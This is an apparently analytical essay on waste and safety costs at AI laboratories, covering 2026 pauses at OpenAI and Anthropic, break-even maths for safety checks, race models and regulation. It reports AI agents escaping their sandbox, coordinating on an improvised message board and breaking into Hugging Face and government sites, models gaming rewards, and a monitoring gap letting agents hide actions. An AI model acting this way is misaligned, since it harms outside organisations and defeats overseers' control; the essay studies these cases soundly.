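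AI developers probably resemble the Indian firms in how poorly they measure some of their own work. The Indian owners failed to adopt better practices because they lacked information about them. AI developers measure the capability of their models constantly, and would soon notice a training method that wasted a third of their chips. They have far fewer reliable measures of safety. Most would have no way of noticing, for instance, the gap that Monteiro Paes and colleagues found between common training methods and the best attainable safety. Waste is therefore more likely to last in safety work and internal procedures than in the training of the main model.

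Fast growth also makes waste more likely. The weavers' directors had no time to keep up good practices, and a company that keeps adding staff and data centres can easily have the same problem. Leibenstein mentions research showing that firms let their costs rise when profits are high. He also mentions advisers' reports of managers who cared about sales and finance and treated running the factory as a minor task.

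Some of this neglect may be sensible. If a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, recovering 10 per cent of it puts the laboratory about 25 days ahead. A reorganisation that recovered the 10 per cent but held up all other work for a month would leave it slightly behind. Stigler would say that a manager who ignores the waste in this case is not making a mistake. The calculation changes if the waste also causes accidents, because ignoring it then does harm beyond the 25-day delay.

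Misplaced incentives are plausible in AI laboratories too. An engineer whose reputation depends on shipping a model by a certain date is in much the same position as the football cutter, even though she isn't paid by the piece. A slower and safer procedure takes her time now, and the benefit goes to the security team, the customers or the public. The remedy in Sialkot was a month's pay for two people in each firm. A laboratory could try something similar by counting safety work in promotions, although it is harder to tell whether an engineer has made a system safer than whether a cutter can use a tool.

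Practices can also disappear when people leave, as many did at the Indian plants. OpenAI's safety team also ended after its leaders left, though that was partly a decision about priorities. Young companies whose staff can easily find other jobs should expect to lose unwritten procedures that only a few people know.

A shortage of skill is a much less likely cause. Consultants could help the weavers because good factory management was already common knowledge elsewhere, but no consultant knows how to train an advanced AI model better than the people who already do it. The exception is ordinary work such as controlling access to computers or investigating accidents, where banks, airlines and hospitals have decades of experience that machine-learning researchers may never have encountered. Good practices should also spread faster between laboratories than between weaving firms, because researchers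 change employers and publish some of their methods.

Leibenstein expected the most waste in firms that faced little competition, but the leading AI laboratories face a great deal. That competition should keep waste low in whatever customers notice, such as price, speed and the quality of answers. It does much less for safety that customers can't see.

Rivalry among laboratories may also be less effective at removing waste than it seems. When customers want more than the efficient firms can supply, a wasteful firm can still sell everything it produces. The badly managed weavers survived in roughly this way, and customers have usually wanted more than Anthropic could supply. Where competition does force a laboratory to cut waste, it also gives the laboratory a reason to put the savings into its next model. Competition therefore makes the second premise more likely to hold but the fourth less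 likely.

An outside rule could change where the savings go, as it did in Bangladesh and California. If laboratories respond as the garment factories did, the rule would work best at those that are already well run. At a laboratory that can't keep track of its own experiments, it might add a committee and paperwork without improving safety.

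## What the incidents and pauses of 2026 show about waste

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after AI agents in their tests got into other organisations' computers without permission. If better checks would have prevented these stoppages, the same mistakes set back both safety and capability. If the companies spent the time on protection that their models needed anyway, the delay was an ordinary consequence of making those models safe.

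### What OpenAI lost

In July, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on several models could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents escaped from their isolated test environment, shared discoveries on a message board they improvised, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 July, OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents.

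OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It delayed its largest planned run for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date as 28 August, 39 days after 20 July, though the delay was shorter if OpenAI had planned to begin the run after 20 July. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

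OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which implies a start on 20 September. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) dates the decision to 25 September, just after OpenAI disclosed that other agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. On OpenAI's dates, the two pauses covered 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, or about a third.

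OpenAI also shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Shelving a model can cost much more than delaying one because the developer has already paid for the training. Some of the work may still be useful for the next model.

OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for its investigation of the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. METR (2026), which investigated the agents' behaviour independently, spent roughly $400,000 on access to AI models. These are small sums for a company of OpenAI's size. Anthropic's research and internal computing cost about $33 million a day in the first half of 2026, so $15 million would have paid for less than half a day of it.

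The delay was probably a larger loss than the investigation, but that loss is harder to estimate because chips can do other work during a pause. Fortune reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued. To take an invented example, if the paused runs would have used 30 per cent of a laboratory's research compute for 14 days, and the chips were half as useful elsewhere, the laboratory would lose 14 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.1 days of research. A model that depends on those runs would still come out 14 days late, so the size of the loss depends on whether it is measured in research time or in release dates.

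OpenAI also took on a permanent overhead by monitoring the reasoning and actions of its most advanced models whenever it trains or tests them with tools. It estimates that this adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored. Anthropic's weapons filter adds about 1 per cent, but its task is easier, since OpenAI's system has to check long sequences of actions for theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. Both systems run their compute-intensive checks only on suspicious cases, so further research may lower OpenAI's overhead too, but OpenAI hasn't yet shown this.

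### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic's largest known diversion of staff began before its July incidents. In early April it started a company-wide effort to improve security, as *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers switched from model training to safety work. Product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

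If each of the 150 engineers spent two or three months on this, Anthropic used 25 to 38 years of engineers' time. That estimate excludes the researchers' time and whatever customers would have gained from the missing features. The dates show that the July incidents did not cause these moves, though Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) could give the impression that they did by listing the moves alongside the pauses that followed the incidents.

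Anthropic had also discarded three days of training in February, after its model Mythos Preview learned to game its rewards. For example, the model piled on disclaimers to collect a reward meant for honesty. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for faults and put those back only after fixing them. Training could continue on environments without faults, so the freeze may have delayed Anthropic's models by much less than a month.

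In the July incidents, Claude models got into real computer systems because an outside tester had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic had removed the models' usual safeguards against hacking for the tests. It then paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

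### Which losses better checks would have prevented

The delay from a pause is due to safety itself if the developer would have lost the same time even with good checks in place. If a less burdensome measure, available beforehand, would have prevented the pause, the delay is due to having skipped safety work.

OpenAI's first pause seems to have resulted mostly from a skipped check. OpenAI was already monitoring models' written reasoning in many of its main training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. It estimates that the monitoring system it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved that system using what it learned from the incident, so the July version might have given less warning.

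Staff also had chances to stop the agents without new technology, but missed them. In late May, an internal team noticed one agent using the message board and others reaching the internet. About a month later, on-call staff decided that an evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents overloaded a shared software-download service and caused an outage. The security team repaired the service and tests resumed, but the leaders responsible for the repair didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Telling them would have taken almost no effort. OpenAI has since made it clearer who must respond to a warning. After the most severe alerts, staff must now stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

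The choice of test questions was another weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution. Dropping every unsolved task would be simpler but would also remove those that show when a new model has learned something difficult.

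The agents' misbehaviour also wasted computing power. Many had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they believed the scoring system also checked how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the system didn't, so the extra work didn't improve their scores. An agent that stopped when stuck would have been safer and cheaper to run.

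OpenAI had a good reason to leave out some safeguards, because it was testing what its models could do. It found that the instructions and software it puts around its models in ChatGPT can make them over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in these tests. But a developer can monitor a model without limiting its skills.

The delay to Astra, OpenAI's next model, is a better example of safety slowing AI development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it would slow Astra's development because the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safety rules required the slowdown, and that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. No earlier check could have made the model's hacking skill harmless.

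The delay gave OpenAI a model that did better on the company's own safety tests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. A company's own tests may overstate how safe its new model is, and OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

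Even so, OpenAI might have avoided part of this delay. It had treated its models as highly capable at hacking since February, so it had reason to build stronger isolation before Astra needed it. That would have meant committing resources earlier to protection that might have proved unnecessary. The six-week hold on the largest run is even harder to classify, because OpenAI gives both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down.

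September's pause began with a configuration error, which a check might have caught. But OpenAI also used the time to have teams of AI agents probe its own defences, and they found flaws that an ordinary settings check would not have revealed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the repair also protects people outside OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli has since released updated versions.

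OpenAI has cut its most advanced training off from the live internet and gives models stored copies of web pages to practise on instead. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company considers live access unnecessary for training and most testing. If so, OpenAI had been exposing other people to risk for very little capability. But it plans to restore wider access once better safeguards justify it, so it presumably expects some benefit from live access. Measuring that benefit would require comparing models trained with and without it.

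Anthropic's July incidents resulted from a skipped check in a narrower sense. For the outside tests, it had relied mainly on one protection, a correctly configured test environment. Confirming before each test that the environment has no internet connection takes little effort, and Anthropic now asks testers to do so. Anthropic had spent heavily on safety that spring, but its monitoring had largely not covered tests, particularly those run by outsiders. It needed to direct some of its spending differently, and a larger budget doesn't fix that kind of waste.

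More checking wouldn't have prevented everything. Anthropic later reported that it had no warning of misbehaviour this severe from its audits before release. OpenAI describes a similar experience in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Employees using a model trained to work on long tasks saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused their access and wrote new tests. In both cases the developer had run a check that didn't work, and repeating it would have wasted more time.

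### When a check pays for itself

A developer can work out whether a check is worth its delay by comparing it with the stoppages that it prevents. With invented numbers, suppose that a check adds two days to every training run, and that a serious failure stops work for three weeks. If the check prevents every such failure, it pays for itself when

chance of a stoppage > 2 ÷ 21 = 9.5%

More generally, the break-even chance is

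c ÷ (q × L)

where c is the number of days the check takes, q is the share of stoppages it prevents, and L is the number of days lost in a stoppage that the developer could have avoided.

| Assumption | Days saved per expected stoppage | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| The check prevents every stoppage | 21 | 9.5% |
| The check prevents half of all stoppages | 10.5 | 19.0% |
| Necessary repairs would have taken 8 of the 21 days anyway | 13 | 15.4% |
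| Each stoppage also holds up two other runs of equal value | 63 | 3.2% |

The second row matters because monitors can fail. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness in OpenAI's systems that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. The third row applies to OpenAI's pauses because OpenAI used them to build protections that more capable models would soon have needed.

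OpenAI's new monitoring would delay a training run more than a two-day check, so it would have to prevent more stoppages to be worthwhile. Suppose that a run takes 60 days and that half of its computing is used to generate the model's attempts at tasks. If monitoring adds 20 per cent to that half, the run takes six days longer on the same chips. Even if monitoring prevented every three-week stoppage, it would save time only if more than about 29 per cent of runs would otherwise have stopped. A developer that considered only its own schedule might reasonably decide not to use it.

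A check can be worthwhile for society even when it isn't for the developer, because a failure can also harm other people. Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in whether or not OpenAI's schedule suffered. If a failure does as much damage outside the company as another 39 days of delay would do inside it, including that damage lowers the break-even chance for the same monitoring from 29 to 10 per cent.

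A developer's past stoppages are also a poor guide to whether it chose well. Suppose it skips the two-day check on ten runs, each with a 5 per cent chance of a three-week stoppage. It saves 20 days of checking and loses 10.5 days on average, so skipping the check is the better choice for its schedule. But it still has a 40 per cent chance of at least one stoppage, after which nearly everyone will say it should have checked.

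If the chance of a stoppage is instead 20 per cent per run, a developer that skips the check saves 20 days over ten runs but loses 42 on average. Yet about one in nine such developers would get through all ten runs without a stoppage and would appear efficient despite having been careless.

### What the record leaves out

Companies report incidents that happened, but they usually have no record of the ones a check prevented. Anthropic suspects that its month of work on training environments prevented worse behaviour in its models. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computers and tampered with its own rewards. Neither the original model nor several public models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly.

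This is good evidence that flawed environments can make a model dangerous. It doesn't show how many of Anthropic's repairs were necessary, because the company trained this model on environments it had chosen for their flaws. In ordinary training, such environments would be a small part of the mix, and some of those Anthropic flagged in April were merely broken. Nobody knows whether fixing half as many would have been enough.

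A broken environment is wasteful even if it does no harm, since a model learns little from a task it can't complete or can pass by cheating. If the flagged environments had used a tenth of Anthropic's reinforcement-learning compute, replacing them would have improved both safety and capability. But Anthropic hasn't reported what share they used, and a flaw in one part of an environment doesn't necessarily make all of it useless.

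The public record also depends on which companies look for incidents. Anthropic found its July incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its own tests. A company that reports no lost time may have excellent checks, may have been lucky, or may not know what its agents have done.

Reports can also arrive too late for a fair comparison. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's claim that it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training too. Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave them reasons to seem careful and to play down their losses.

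### Speed and faults in software development

Anthropic's trouble with training environments started when it built them faster than it could check them. By spring 2026 automated monitors were flagging problems, but people still had to decide what to do about each one. Some reviewers dismissed real faults as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long.

Slowing down can lose a team very little in this situation, as an invented example shows. Suppose that AI tools let a team make 200 environments a week instead of 100, but its reviewers can check only 130. The other 70 join a queue, which after ten weeks holds 700 environments, more than five weeks of work for the reviewers. If the team makes only 130 a week, it gets as many checked environments and can move the spare staff to reviewing. If it makes 200 and uses the unchecked 70 as well, and one in ten of those is faulty,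 it adds seven faulty environments to training every week.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar imbalance in software development, where AI increased coding activity far more than it increased releases. A shortage of reviewers could explain this, but so could a lack of good ideas for new products, or extra code that wasn't worth much. Counting lines of code, like counting training environments, can therefore make a developer seem more productive than it is.

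Software practice carries over fairly well to the ordinary programs around an AI model, such as test environments, access controls and monitors. Engineers can change these in small steps and undo mistakes quickly. Mistakes in training are harder to fix because the model keeps learning from a fault until someone notices it. Anthropic lost only three days on Mythos Preview because it spotted the problem early and had saved a copy of the model from before the problem began. It didn't detect a tendency to game rewards in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, until late in training.

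The earlier a check catches a fault in a training run, the more training time it saves. If a fault appears on day 10, staff who find it on day 13 lose three days by going back to a saved copy, while staff who find it on day 40 lose 30. Checking every three days instead of once a month could prevent most of that loss, if the check recognises the fault.

That condition is easier to meet in most software than in AI models. A programmer can usually write down what a payment system should do and test whether it does. Nobody has a complete test for whether an agent will stay within its instructions during a long task, especially if it finds an opportunity that the testers didn't foresee. Better processes could have saved much of the time that OpenAI and Anthropic lost to open internet connections, unreported warnings and broken tasks. But the companies had to learn what to look for before they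 could catch the failures that their tests couldn't detect.

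## Why developers skip cheap measures and drop costly ones

Some of the checks that OpenAI and Anthropic lacked in July 2026 would have taken almost no time, and both companies were already spending money on other kinds of safety. A company can miss an easy measure because nobody thinks of it, or skip one because the people it wants to satisfy wouldn't notice. With measures that take a lot of time or money, a company may also worry about falling behind its competitors if it adopts them alone.

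### How a single developer chooses

In Redwood Research's safety-usefulness model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, called its safety budget. Within this budget, the developer chooses the measures that add the most safety for each unit of usefulness lost.

Suppose a developer has a budget of 6 units and can choose among five measures. The numbers are invented.

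| Measure | Usefulness lost | Danger removed | Approval won from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that test environments are offline | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Monitor agents working inside the company | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Tighten access to the company's servers | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Refuse more questions on sensitive subjects | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Set up a public advisory board | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The developer in the model takes the first three measures, which use up the budget and remove 19 units of danger. It would never skip the offline check, which removes the most danger per unit of budget.

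Redwood Research thinks the model fits two kinds of developer. The first shares safety advocates' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a competitor is a year behind and the developer believes it would be a disaster if that competitor caught up. Capability research can raise this developer's safety budget, because a company with a comfortable lead gains less from additional speed. The effect is weaker in practice because advances leak to rivals through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

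The other developer cares less about the danger but has to make some concessions, for example because valuable employees threaten to leave. If those employees can demand 6 units of concessions of their choice, they will ask for the same three measures. They can also check that the company keeps its word, because they work there.

The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. Employees may complain about whatever they happen to have read about. Outside assessors have to focus on risks they can explain to their audience. Legislators have to name measures in advance, choose ones that an inspector can verify, and get them past the companies' lobbyists. A developer under such pressure looks for the measures that win the most approval for the usefulness they sacrifice.

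In the example, the developer would choose the extra refusals, the advisory board and the tighter access. These win 13 units of approval instead of 6, but they remove only 6 units of danger. The developer gives up the same amount of usefulness for less than a third of the safety.

Better management won't fix this wasted safety spending, because the company is getting what it wanted. The people pressuring the company have to ask for something else. The waste also distorts estimates of the alignment tax, since anyone who studied this developer would conclude that safety has to cost three times what it actually needs to.

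Redwood Research gives reasons to expect this behaviour but doesn't measure how common it is. The missed warnings at OpenAI fit its account, because no outsider could see whether staff passed on an internal alert. But ordinary confusion about who was responsible would explain them equally well.

### What competitors do to the choice

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

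A much simpler race shows why. Let each of N firms put a share x of its resources into speed. Its chance of winning is its share of the industry's total speed, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is x. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster costs every firm 1, whoever caused it. No firm can then gain by changing its own share when

x = (N − 1) ÷ (3N − 1)

| Firms | Share put into speed, and chance of disaster | Expected payoff to each firm | Payoff to a firm that withdraws |
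|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | +0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 | −0.31 |

With more than three firms, all would be better off if nobody raced. They race anyway, because a firm that withdraws gives up its chance of winning but still suffers if another firm causes a disaster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar threshold in the number of firms in their fuller model. Dziuda says in a summary from her university, UChicago Harris (2026), that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

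Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the same critical market size. In a market with fewer firms than that, they make AGI safer because each firm can put more into both speed and safety, while in a larger market they make it more dangerous.

Fear of catastrophe restrains a firm only to the extent that the firm's own choices affect the danger. Suppose a firm expects to gain 10 by racing, and faces a 30 per cent chance of losing 50 in a catastrophe whether it races or not. Its expected payoff is −5 if it races and −15 if it stays out, so racing is better by 10, and would still be better by 10 if the catastrophe meant losing 5,000. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a result like this for the timing of deployment. That result is probably too pessimistic for companies that believe their own precautions make a difference,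 as in the simplified race, where firms put less into speed when the potential disaster is worse.

### Whether one firm can slow the others

According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower, safer approach should lead its competitors to slow down too, which can leave all the firms better off.

The simplified race gives the same result for two firms. If one irreversibly halves its speed share to 10 per cent, the other's best response is to cut its own from 20 to 15.5 per cent. The chance of disaster falls from 20 to 13 per cent. The first firm's payoff rises slightly, from 0.20 to 0.22, and its rival's nearly doubles, to 0.38, so each would prefer the other to go first.

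With five firms, a firm no longer benefits from committing alone. If one firm halves its share, the other four cut theirs only from 28.6 to 27.5 per cent. The chance of disaster falls by less than 3 percentage points, and the firm that halved its share ends up worse off than before. If all five halve their shares together, the chance of disaster halves and every firm's payoff rises from −0.14 to +0.03.

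Companies in this position have a selfish reason to want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone protects each company from its competitors. Bueno de Mesquita suggests this may be one reason AI leaders call for stricter rules while spending billions to go faster.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends the model of a single laboratory's compute to three competing laboratories. When they race, they reach the model's endpoint in the same 18 months. Under a common limit on research, set in their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 per cent instead of 75 per cent. Requiring every laboratory to devote a quarter of its compute to safety, with no limit on speed, would lower the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 per cent.

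These figures are again only illustrative. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories put half their compute into research, then worked out how strong the contest must be to make them do so. The model therefore can't show that competition is why real laboratories move fast. The comparison between the two rules is more useful, although it again assumes that safety research works.

Competition can also make firms too slow to deploy. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies deploy too early when the first to market gains a lasting advantage, but may hold back when they can learn from a rival's mistakes. The second case seems more likely for a bank deciding whether to use AI agents than for the companies building the most advanced models.

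### Cheaper compute and cheaper safety

If safety were held back only by a lack of resources, cheaper chips would make AI safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when this is true. They assume that

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 per cent chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance grow with compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance improves.

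Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and that a developer with an 80 per cent chance of avoiding disaster doubles its compute but divides it in the same proportions as before. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 82.6 per cent. If θ is 1, it stays at 80 per cent. If θ is 2, it falls to 73.9 per cent, because the developer's systems become dangerous faster than its safety work improves.

Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold applies when developers can also change how they divide their compute. Among identical competitors, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, and less likely if θ is smaller. They found this by solving the model for many sets of numbers and did not prove it. Nobody knows θ for advanced AI, and it could be negative where customers won't buy an unsafe product, as with self-driving cars.

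Subsidies for a single developer can backfire in the same model. A very large subsidy makes disaster unlikely, because the developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. A modest one may leave rivals close enough to catch up by skimping on safety. Even helping the developer that fears disaster most can increase the danger, if it provokes a less careful rival. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* concludes that it would probably be much better to give discounts only to developers that pass a safety audit.

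Safety research can backfire too. Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds software for exploring such models, describes a scenario in which a breakthrough lets companies make their systems safe with little loss of performance. Every company learns of it, but a few years later their systems are as risky as before, because the companies have used the extra safety to take chances they would previously have avoided. Some drivers similarly go faster when they wear a seat belt. This effect is called risk compensation, and competition strengthens it.

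For example, suppose the chance of a serious accident rises with the square of a system's capability, and is 10 per cent at a capability of 100. A new technique halves the chance at every level. A company that keeps capability at 100 now faces a 5 per cent chance. If it raises capability to 120, the chance is 7.2 per cent, so it keeps a little over half of the safety gain. If it was already content with a 10 per cent chance, it can raise capability to 141, which brings the chance back to 10 per cent.

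In this last case, the public is no safer than before. The company would still see this as a negative alignment tax, because a safety technique made a much more capable product possible and nothing got worse. A claim that safety work "paid for itself" therefore has to include the level of risk after the company has adjusted.

Risk compensation is weaker when companies can't easily go faster. If the most capable system anyone knows how to build has a capability of 110, the example company's chance of an accident can't exceed 6.05 per cent. Modeling Cooperation points out that safety research may therefore help most with reckless companies, which are already going as fast as they can. It considers a rise in total risk possible but highly unlikely in practice.

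### When customers pay for safety

Many buyers of AI value safety, though all these models of the race assume that it does little to help a company compete. A travel agency whose chatbot gives customers bad legal advice loses money and reputation, and will pay for an AI system that does this less often.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider whose customers are competing firms that bear the cost of accidents and can reduce it by training the model further on their own data. Competition leads these firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. But stronger competition doesn't always lead to more safety, because it also reduces the profit firms gain from any improvement.

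The provider tends to do too little safety work. Suppose an improvement would cost it $60 million and save its customers $100 million. If it can recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it takes in $50 million and loses $10 million overall. Together, the customers would gladly pay more, but each negotiates separately.

A rule that makes the provider do more safety training may not raise the total if it requires too little. Suppose the firms want 100 units of safety training and the provider supplies 30, so they add the other 70. If a regulator makes the provider supply 60, the firms add only 40 and the total is still 100. The total rises only if the provider must supply more than 100.

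Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes an AI model less useful, reasoning that developers can use existing techniques to avoid the alignment tax. Tsoy's analysis therefore explains when firms will spend money on safety, but doesn't test whether they would accept a less capable product. It also leaves out catastrophes.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains why the difference between accidents and catastrophes matters. A company loses sales when its product hurts its buyers, at least if they can tell it is unsafe. Even then, competition has mixed effects. Makers of similar products may compete on safety, but the more competitors there are, the fewer sales each has to cover the cost of safety research.

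When an accident hurts outsiders, customers have no reason to leave, so the main restraint on the company is the threat of being sued. That threat is weak for rare catastrophes, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Suppose a company with $20 billion in assets faces a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only $20 million. A precaution that removed the danger for $50 million a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company more than it saved.

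One of Trout's examples of such an accident is a model that escapes to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. The Hugging Face break-in was similar, though far less damaging.

Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, preferably from a specialist insurer owned by the developers it covers. Developers would then pay for a remote risk every year through premiums, which the insurer could lower for those that take precautions. This could make the $50 million precaution worth buying, but only if the insurer can judge how much the precaution reduces the risk, which is very hard for accidents that have never happened. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research.

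### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic made a costly promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks. The policy set out the protections that models would need at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before models reached the next level.

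On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped this commitment. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argued in its announcement that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

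Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and regular risk reports with provisions for outside review. These measures set back capability far less than a long pause would. They may still be worth having if outsiders use the reports to demand better ones.

Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely think the company broke its word. Some of them conclude that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but to do nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

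*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post on the revision, replies that Anthropic was always free to change the policy. Earlier versions included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought the policy was a binding promise.

If the post is right, the old pledge was never the kind of commitment that slows rivals in the race models, because competitors have no reason to hold back in response to a promise that lapses if they don't. This weakens the charge that Anthropic gave up a restraint on the industry, but it supports the critics' broader point that outsiders can't rely on a voluntary pledge once keeping it hurts the developer.

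Anthropic's argument about weaker developers is plausible, because a lone pause would probably do little to slow several close rivals. But any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same convenient argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. The argument also depends on Anthropic being safer than the companies that would overtake it, which is partly Anthropic's own judgment.

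The revision is better evidence of how much Anthropic expected to lose by pausing than of how much it would lose, because the company dropped the pledge without having measured the loss in a real case. Its pauses that summer were partial and mostly lasted weeks, whereas the old pledge could have meant stopping for as long as the protections took to build, while competitors carried on.

### Which measures need a rule

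A developer doesn't need a rule to adopt a measure that leaves it better off whatever its rivals do. Examples include training methods that protect a model's general skills, filters that run an expensive check only on suspicious requests, and clear instructions about who must act on a warning. Where developers neglect such measures, the remedies are better information and better incentives for staff.

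Developers also improve reliability and protect against ordinary mistakes without much compulsion, because customers pay for both. Customers need to be able to tell which products are better, though, so independent test results are useful. Where a provider would do too little because its customers bargain separately, a minimum standard can help if it requires more than those customers would arrange for themselves.

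A filter that stops strangers from getting help with weapons protects people who aren't customers. Some developers won't adopt it without a rule or liability backed by insurance. Complying with such a rule would take about 1 per cent of inference compute, which a large company could easily accept. Prescribing the design would be a mistake, because a law that copied Anthropic's first filter would have fixed the overhead at more than 20 per cent. A regulator could instead require a certain level of resistance to attack and let developers find the cheapest way to provide it.

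That approach works only where testers can measure the result. Redwood Research expects companies to run risks of AI takeover so high that no regulator would knowingly permit them, so it doubts that a legal limit on that risk would work. A company would probably pass with an inaccurate risk assessment.

It is harder to leave monitoring as heavy as OpenAI's to developers, since much of the benefit goes to others. The case for a common rule is even stronger for long delays. Much of what a developer loses by pausing alone is its position relative to its rivals, which it would keep if they all paused for the same time. A common rule would therefore reduce what each developer loses by pausing and make the pause harder to avoid, though customers would still lose from the delay.

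The leading American companies have no such rule. The White House accord provides for safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. A national law would not cover foreign competitors, and Jensen and colleagues warn that governments may regulate too lightly to help their own companies win.
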